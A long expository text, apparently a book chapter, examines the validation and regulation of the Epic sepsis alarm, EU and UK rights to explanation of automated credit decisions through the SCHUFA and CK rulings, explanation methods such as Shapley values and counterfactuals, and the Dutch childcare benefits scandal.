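When staff respond to an alarm, they change the data later used to judge it. Suppose that 100 patients are heading for sepsis, and the alarm flags 60 of them along with 240 others. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent and its positive predictive value is 20 per cent. Doctors treat the 60 promptly, and 30 of them never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records now contain 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged. Sensitivity appears to be 43 per cent and positive predictive value 10 per cent, because the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented are counted as false alarms.

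The error can also go the other way. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016, orders for cultures and antibiotics indicate a suspected infection, which counts as sepsis if the patient's organ function is also getting worse. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both as a precaution, a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason can be recorded as a sepsis case. If this happens to 30 of the 240, and the alerts prevent no cases of sepsis, sensitivity appears to be 69 per cent and the predictive value 30 per cent. If either number changes over time, the hospital can't tell from these records alone whether the model, the patients or the doctors have changed.

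Running the model silently avoids the problem, because staff can't react to scores they never see. But this is only practical before a hospital starts to rely on the alarm. Afterwards, the hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and compare deaths, but that group would go without a warning that might help. Retraining adds a further risk, because a model fitted to records in which flagged patients received early treatment and recovered may rate similar patients as low-risk.

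Patients also change for reasons unrelated to the alarm. *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) calls such changes dataset shift and warns that they can damage accuracy in ways developers never anticipated. The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case, since the disease causes many of the same signs as sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts increased in the pandemic's first weeks although the hospitals had fewer patients. Hospitals can notice such a surge by counting alerts, without determining who had sepsis.

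### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new version adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model. The new version adds up the results of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the old formula. Hospitals can refit it to their own patients.

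*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted the model. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the alarm caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable early score |
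|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old model, running silently in the background, did worse everywhere, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new model still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. This improvement addresses much of the criticism by Kamran and colleagues.

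The last column leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the new model is unreliable in that hour unless a count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so the alarm gave advance warning of about 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of cases, not 60. Staff there and elsewhere would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next twelve hours.

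Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have prompted the orders that define sepsis, and so inflated the new model's accuracy. This could also bias the comparison in the new model's favour, because nobody saw the old model's scores. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. Silent testing of both models wasn't feasible because the hospitals already depended on alerts.

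Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, did run the new model silently, without refitting it to its patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations. They first used one score per hospitalisation, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay, and the AUC was 0.86. They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to spare staff, the average AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful ones.

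The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it may understate the model's overall performance. It compares patients only with others at the same stage of their stay, so it leaves out any accuracy the score gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 35,076 emergency visits that found an AUC of 0.90 by the one-score method. A hospital choosing an alarm would need to know which method produced the figure on the information sheet.

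Practice has been slow to change despite better evidence. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Approval in advance, with planned changes

The first Epic model spread under what the 2021 researchers called "loose federal regulations". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, doesn't review all software that advises doctors. A 2016 law exempts some of it if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and the agency has recently relaxed its oversight of such tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Being able to review the basis for a high score offers limited protection if that basis is the doctor's own order for antibiotics.

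Some makers of sepsis tools do seek FDA review. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* notes that the FDA authorised the first AI sepsis tool, from another company, in 2024. Bayesian Health announced a clearance for its own tool in May 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

Manufacturers normally need new permission for significant changes to an authorised device, which is awkward for learned components that benefit from regular retraining. Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its original application, and if the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must also remain safe and effective.

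The FDA set out its current advice in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should contain:

1. A description of the intended changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data to use and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

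A company with a sepsis alarm might plan to refit it every year on each hospital's records. Its protocol could require the new version to catch at least 60 per cent of cases in a fresh sample, and at least 50 per cent in every age group. If the new version fell short, the hospital would keep the old one. The FDA would then approve the procedure and its limits before seeing the resulting versions. A change outside the plan, such as extending the alarm from adults to children, would generally need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market, from the simplest clearance to full approval of the riskiest devices.

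The plan offers a limited guarantee that depends on the quality of the tests in the protocol. If the company counts scores produced after doctors have begun treatment, each refitted version could pass the tests while getting better at copying doctors but not at warning them. A reviewer can prevent this by asking in advance how the protocol dates the start of sepsis and how it treats scores produced after treatment begins.

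### How much monitoring takes place

The FDA accepts that testing before sale isn't enough. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports that the agency said that year that many AI devices had been evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency had by then authorised 1,250 AI-enabled devices. It asked for comments on how to measure performance in use and, as RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports, on what should trigger a response. Its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, said that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft only recommends such monitoring, whereas the EU's AI Act requires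 it by law for high-risk systems.

Most makers of AI-enabled devices have not used the new flexibility and have no change control plan, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They may still monitor their devices, because a company can monitor a product it never intends to change. But a company without a plan has more reason to put off a correction that would need a new application.

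Hospitals do some of the checking themselves. In a national survey analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61 per cent of hospitals that used predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. These figures may overstate how much checking hospitals do, since a single test before launch would count. The editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, which a large university hospital can afford more easily than a small rural one.

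### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations if requiring them makes systems less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. They rely on evidence that patients benefit. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that this would save lives, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs increased deaths. London would therefore permit opaque systems only for particular tasks in which tests have shown them to be accurate and reliable.

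The best reply is that a learned score is less like a drug than London's comparison requires. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and people respond to it in broadly similar ways. A sepsis score also depends on how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts and how soon doctors order antibiotics. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. A successful test at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about the next, and knowing some of what the score relies on helps people judge whether the result will hold elsewhere. Someone who knows that antibiotic orders raise the score can predict that it will add little where doctors already treat early.

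London could answer that each hospital should keep testing the score for itself. Kamran and colleagues exposed the leakage with such a test, by changing which scores they counted, without analyzing the formula. But they had a reason to try this because they knew that sepsis models can include treatments among their inputs. A list of inputs was enough to provide that reason, and any developer can supply one, though it is much less than a full explanation.

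His comparison also implies a higher standard of testing than most medical AI has met. Trials of a new drug typically compare patients who receive it with similar patients who don't. Validations of Epic's models mostly measured how well scores matched diagnoses, and Wong and colleagues did not design their four-system study to measure whether the new alarm reduced deaths.

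## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A hospital can compare thousands of sepsis scores with what later happened to its patients, but someone turned down because of a credit score has only one decision to examine and usually loses the chance to prove it wrong by paying on time. European law gives such people a right to an explanation. The leading judgment on what that right includes concerned an Austrian phone contract costing €10 a month. Computer scientists have developed several ways to explain single decisions, but the explanations seldom show whether a decision was right.

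### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

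The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71 of the GDPR, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the main exchange, from 2017. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no such right. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that this was the wrong question, because the regulation's separate rights had to be read together.

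Credit agencies also argued in their defence that they only calculate scores and leave the decisions to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked the German agency SCHUFA for information about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgment *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22.

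The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe one and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score. Under the ruling, national courts judge how strongly a particular lender relied on a score.

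### CK and the credit agency

A woman identified in court papers as CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode, had found her not creditworthy enough. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what followed.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic it had used. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour.

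That judgment was final, but CK still received nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

1. the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
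2. the mathematical formula;
3. the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
4. the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want this, because the score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

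In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which suspended it until after the SCHUFA decision. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the judgment that CK was trying to enforce. The ruling didn't settle her dispute, because in such cases the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court decides the outcome, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

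### What the agency must explain

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

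Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement, because few phone customers could use either, even if accurate. A company must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. It also required the agency to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

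CK may understand an explanation without being able to check it. "Your address lowered your score" is clear, but she couldn't tell whether it was true. Much of the expert's list was meant to make such checks possible, but the CJEU didn't adopt the list as a minimum. Someone with access to the formula and the data may therefore have to check the agency's account. Data protection authorities have the power to demand both, but a person like CK depends on them to use it.

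### How courts weigh trade secrets

If a company believes that a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the ruling requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the applicant may see all or part of the information, but the applicant should not be left with nothing.

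Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance. The company can still keep its formula from competitors, but it no longer has the final say on what counts as secret. Each contested case requires a judge or official who can understand the model, which could be slow if many applicants ask.

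### A secret score in a criminal court

An American court had earlier accepted much more secrecy in a case where much more was at stake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company kept secret how it weighted his answers and he couldn't challenge the result.

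The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other sufficient reasons. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a warning in reports to judges that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

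CK had separate rights to check whether her data were correct and to learn how the company had used them, so checking the inputs alone wouldn't have been enough. The comparison with Loomis's case isn't exact, since the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing and a human judge sentenced him. But a judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable still can't tell from the warning whether a particular defendant's score is wrong, or by how much.

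### Dividing a score among its inputs

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) argues that a bank needs to explain each credit decision, including which of the applicant's characteristics counted most against them. One popular method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members according to what each contributes. Explanation software treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the earnings.

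Take a lender whose model estimates the risk of default, in per cent, as

risk = 6 × (1 + m) / x

where x is monthly income in thousands of pounds and m is the number of missed payments in the past two years. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 5 per cent. An applicant with an income of £2,000 and one missed payment has a risk of 6 × 2 / 2 = 6 per cent, so the lender refuses her. A formula this short hardly needs explaining, which makes it easy to see what an explanation adds or leaves out.

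The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and S is any group of inputs that excludes i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a reference customer. The formula gives the average change in the output when input i switches from the reference customer's value to the applicant's, over every order in which the inputs could switch.

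If the reference customer earns £3,000 and has missed no payments, the four outputs are:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 1 / 3 = 2% |
| Income | 6 × 1 / 2 = 3% |
| Missed payment | 6 × 2 / 3 = 4% |
| Both | 6 × 2 / 2 = 6% |

With two inputs, both weights in the formula are ½, so

φ(income) = ½ (3 − 2) + ½ (6 − 4) = 1.5

φ(missed payment) = ½ (4 − 2) + ½ (6 − 3) = 2.5

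The values add up to 4 percentage points, the gap between the applicant's 6 per cent and the reference customer's 2 per cent. By this explanation, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal.

But the result depends on the reference customer. If that customer earned £6,000 instead, the four outputs would be 1, 3, 2 and 6 per cent, and the Shapley values would be 3 for income and 2 for the missed payment. Income would now be the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Both sets of values are correct, but they come from comparing her with different customers. Many programs average over a large group of customers, which makes the choice less arbitrary, but somebody still has to pick the group.

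Computing time is another problem. A model with twenty inputs has more than a million groups to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit one type of model.

### "With this income you would have been accepted"

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017. The software looks for the point x′ closest to the applicant's data x that the lender would accept:

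minimise distance(x, x′), subject to risk(x′) ≤ 5%

If the same applicant's missed payment stays on her record, she needs 6 × 2 / x ≤ 5, which gives x ≥ 2.4. The lender can tell her, "With a monthly income of £2,400, you would have been accepted." This is close to what the CJEU suggested for CK, and it doesn't reveal the formula. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes another advantage, which is that software can produce such statements without opening the black box.

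An equally true counterfactual is that, without the missed payment, her risk would have been 3 per cent and the lender would have accepted her at her present income. Which change is smaller depends on how the software weighs £400 a month against one missed payment. If she missed the payment 21 months ago, it will drop out of the calculation in three months, so a lender that mentions only her income might send her looking for a better-paid job when she could wait. Neither change guarantees that she will be accepted, since the lender may have retrained its model by the time she reapplies.

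### Evidence against relying on the explanations

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including German credit records and the American records used to study COMPAS. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and even about whether an input raised or lowered the score. When the researchers asked data scientists how they dealt with such conflicts, many said they relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

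Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. LIME fits a straight-line model to the black box's outputs for cases close to the applicant, so it measures how sensitive the score is to small changes. Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. But a refused applicant who receives only one list of reasons won't know that another method would have produced a different one.

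In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues considered feature attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the gap between the output and a reference, and the attributions for a sum of two models must equal the sum of the attributions for each. Shapley values have both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models such as most neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting whether a small increase in an input will raise or lower the output.

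A model with one input shows why. If an applicant with an income of £2,000 has a risk of 6 per cent and the reference customer, with £3,000, has a risk of 2 per cent, the attribution for income must be 4 percentage points. It would be the same whether an extra £100 lowered her risk, raised it or left it unchanged, because it depends only on the risks at those two incomes. The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values fail on every real model, and many credit models change smoothly enough for the values to be a useful guide. But the applicant can't tell from the values whether the model that assessed her is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know what a change would do can often run the model again with the changed input.

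In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a small group of legal experts also found explanations of a loan decision, written for a lay applicant, hard to understand and short on information. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods with several areas of European law and concluded that each area requires different properties. None of the methods fully met the requirements, especially for correctness and for estimates of how far to trust an explanation. A company that wants to hide its real reasons can also choose or design misleading explanations.

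### Explaining a decision and showing that it is wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone overturn a refusal. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. She might take this seemingly absurd result to the lender as proof of a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that if her intuition about loan size is right, the model must be wrong about some case similar to hers, but it could still be right about her. Since most models are wrong about some cases, this gives the lender little reason to change its decision.

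They identify three kinds of evidence that give it a better reason. One is incorrect data. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, correcting the record cuts the applicant's risk from 6 to 3 per cent, and the lender must accept her under its own rule. To find such mistakes, she needs to see her data and try corrected values on the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also notes that explaining a model's internal logic may not reveal errors that arise outside it.

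New evidence can also justify overruling the score. The applicant might show that she missed the payment because her bank's website was down, which the model cannot take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models' predictions aren't that good, and a loan officer may misjudge an excuse, so in practice the two sides would have to negotiate.

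The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks by the same procedure and on the same records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Forty accept the applicant and sixty refuse her. If the facts on file justify accepting her, sixty networks are wrong, and if they justify refusing her, forty are. So the chance that a randomly chosen network is wrong about her is at least

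min(40/100, 60/100) = 40%

This lower bound can never exceed one half, so it is a better reason for a person to take a fresh look at the decision than for reversing it automatically. A low bound doesn't show that the decision was correct, because all 100 networks may share the same mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU hasn't gone that far. Lenders could also object that training many models is expensive and that letting applicants query one may expose trade secrets. The researchers accept that these are real problems, but reply that it may be doubtful whether a lender should automate a decision at all if it can't support a meaningful challenge to that decision.

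Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the law should require a justification instead of a technical explanation. He says judges aren't expected to describe which neurons fired, but they must connect the facts to the law in an argument that others can challenge. They also can't justify a verdict just by saying that an expert witness recommended it, and he thinks the same rule should apply to a bank that buys a credit score from another company. A refused applicant would then learn which facts counted, why they were relevant and which contractual or legal provisions applied.

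This is more useful to an applicant than a list of weights. But a bank could write a persuasive justification unrelated to its reasons for refusing her. CK had already received an account that seemed to contradict the facts. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" guards against false justifications, but only if someone compares the justification with the model. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate, though it is disputed whether the reasons such models give are truthful.

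### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also rejects the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful facts such as income and payment history.

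Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 contest run by the American credit-scoring company FICO. Teams received records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and had to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin reported in 2019 that its accuracy was within 1 per cent of the best black boxes they tried, a difference small enough to be due to chance in the choice of records. Her team also found three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as the reoffending tool COMPAS.

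She expects this generally because many different models often fit the same data equally well, and when they do, at least one is likely to be simple. Freiesleben and colleagues use the same fact to challenge individual refusals.

The credit evidence supports a narrower conclusion than some readers draw from it. Specialists had already condensed people's credit files into the 23 inputs FICO supplied, doing much of the processing a neural network might otherwise do. A black box might gain more accuracy from raw bank transactions or text. A one-percentage-point difference in accuracy, if real, would also mean 10,000 more mistakes per million applicants, which a lender could reasonably want to avoid.

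The people affected by a simple model may also not understand it, since, as Górski notes, even logistic regression takes some mathematical skill. Simple models can also have faults. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, but it still relied on orders that doctors had already placed. Someone has to look for such faults, though they are easier to find in a model with a few clear terms.

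Rudin suggests banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems hard to object to in lending, where this comparison is easy to make. Banks might not find it much of a burden, since Górski reports that they already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. The CJEU's ruling requires neither measure and lets a lender use any model, as long as the lender can explain the result.

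### New rules and a large fine

Lenders in the EU now face a more specific duty. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation when a credit check involves automated processing of their data. They can also give their point of view and have a person review the decision. Under the GDPR, the automated process has to settle the decision or come close to it, but under the directive it is enough that the lender used one. Górski still finds it unclear what a lender must say about the "logic" of its assessment. An ordinary phone contract isn't a credit agreement, so someone in CK's position would still have to rely on the GDPR. (Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for certain high-risk systems where other EU law doesn't already provide one.)

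Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given companies in Britain more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get a human involved and contest the result. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so merely approving whatever the computer recommends doesn't count. The CJEU's 2025 ruling doesn't bind British courts, so they may settle on a different standard of explanation.

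The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber $966 million for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Sterling reported for Reuters on 21 August 2026 in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board on 8 October, gives the authority's findings. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers whom they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports the crucial finding that no human took part in these decisions, and that blocked drivers could not earn money through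 the platform.

Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of 171 drivers in 2020, six years before the fine. Such fines go to the state, so drivers who lost income have to seek compensation separately.

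## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: harm found and repaired late

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many of them, like the drivers whom Uber blocked, have waited years for redress. The authority used a machine-learning model to select claims for checking, and for several years the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Because the rules were harsh and officials applied them rigidly, small errors then left parents with ruinous debts.

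### How the model picked claims

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. It covers from a third of the cost of registered childcare for high-income families to 96 per cent for the poorest. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so families can easily end up owing money. Advance payment also attracts fraud. In one scheme, criminals brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names, gave them a little cash and kept the rest.

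In 2013 the benefits office, a division of the tax authority, began using what it called a risk classification model. The most detailed account of it is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2020. The model worked like this:

1. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
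2. Training produced a scorecard, which assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month the model applied the scorecard to all new applications and changes, and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Officials checked the 100 claims with the highest scores by hand. The office also said that, in principle, it checked every claim that scored above 0.8.

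The officials couldn't see which indicators had raised a score. They could withhold payment while they asked the family for documents, then release it with arrears if the documents satisfied them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the immediate effect of selection simply as a suspension of benefits.

Amnesty calls the model a black box, and it was one to the officials and parents who dealt with it, because the office kept it secret. The office could have ended that secrecy at any time. A scorecard is among the easiest kinds of learned model to read, and the regulator's investigators found the nationality indicator by looking at eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019. An official with the right scorecard and a family's data could have added up the points and told the parents what had counted against them.

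### Nationality as an indicator

For nationality, the model recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch. In the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. Without the points for the other indicators, this nine-point difference doesn't show how often nationality decided who was checked. The head of the benefits office told investigators that being foreign made an incorrect claim more likely but could not produce a high score by itself.

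Foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model used nationality instead of residence status. A Polish mother registered in Rotterdam had the same right to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, yet her nationality raised her score as much as if she had no right to claim. The regulator pointed out that the office could have used an indicator for lawful residence, which would have predicted eligibility better and depended less on nationality. Because this less intrusive method was available, the regulator ruled the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

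The office had dropped the nationality indicator by October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had decided that it was unfair. Had it still helped, the office might have kept it, and the regulator's objection would have applied just as much.

The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passports they held, though news reports often said that the tax authority had penalised dual nationality. The dual-nationality violation was storing data that the office didn't need for its work. In May 2018, its main system still listed a second nationality for 1.4 million people.

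Amnesty goes further than the regulator and calls the model racial profiling, on the grounds that nationality is part of ethnicity. The regulator found too little evidence that the office had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would. One of Amnesty's examples shows why it helps to distinguish the model from the officials. Civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the former Dutch Antilles are generally Dutch citizens, so the nationality indicator would not have raised their scores. Any prejudice against them came from people who chose cases by hand.

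### How the rules multiplied the harm

Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or €14,400, and the parents must pay the other €600 but pay only €500. The tax authority read the law to mean that it could reclaim the whole benefit if parents paid less than their full contribution, so this family would owe €14,400 for falling €100 short. The rule hit the poorest families hardest because they had received the most. A rich family with the same costs would have received about €5,000 and would owe only that much.

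Officials could also label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If those parents had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Parents with this finding against them could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal found that the office had used the €3,000 limit solely to process thousands of instalment requests faster. This rule was simple enough for anyone to understand, but it did as much damage as anything the model did.

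The committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The tax authority also had a financial incentive to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right, because it had to show that its new fraud detection paid for itself.

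Many investigations began without the model. A special team looked for organised fraud, often at childminding agencies, and typically started from a tip from the police or a health inspector. It sometimes looked up risk scores for extra information but, according to the tax authority, did not use them to choose cases. In 2014 a warning about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to retrieve data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their analysis found no link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that a link with location was more likely.

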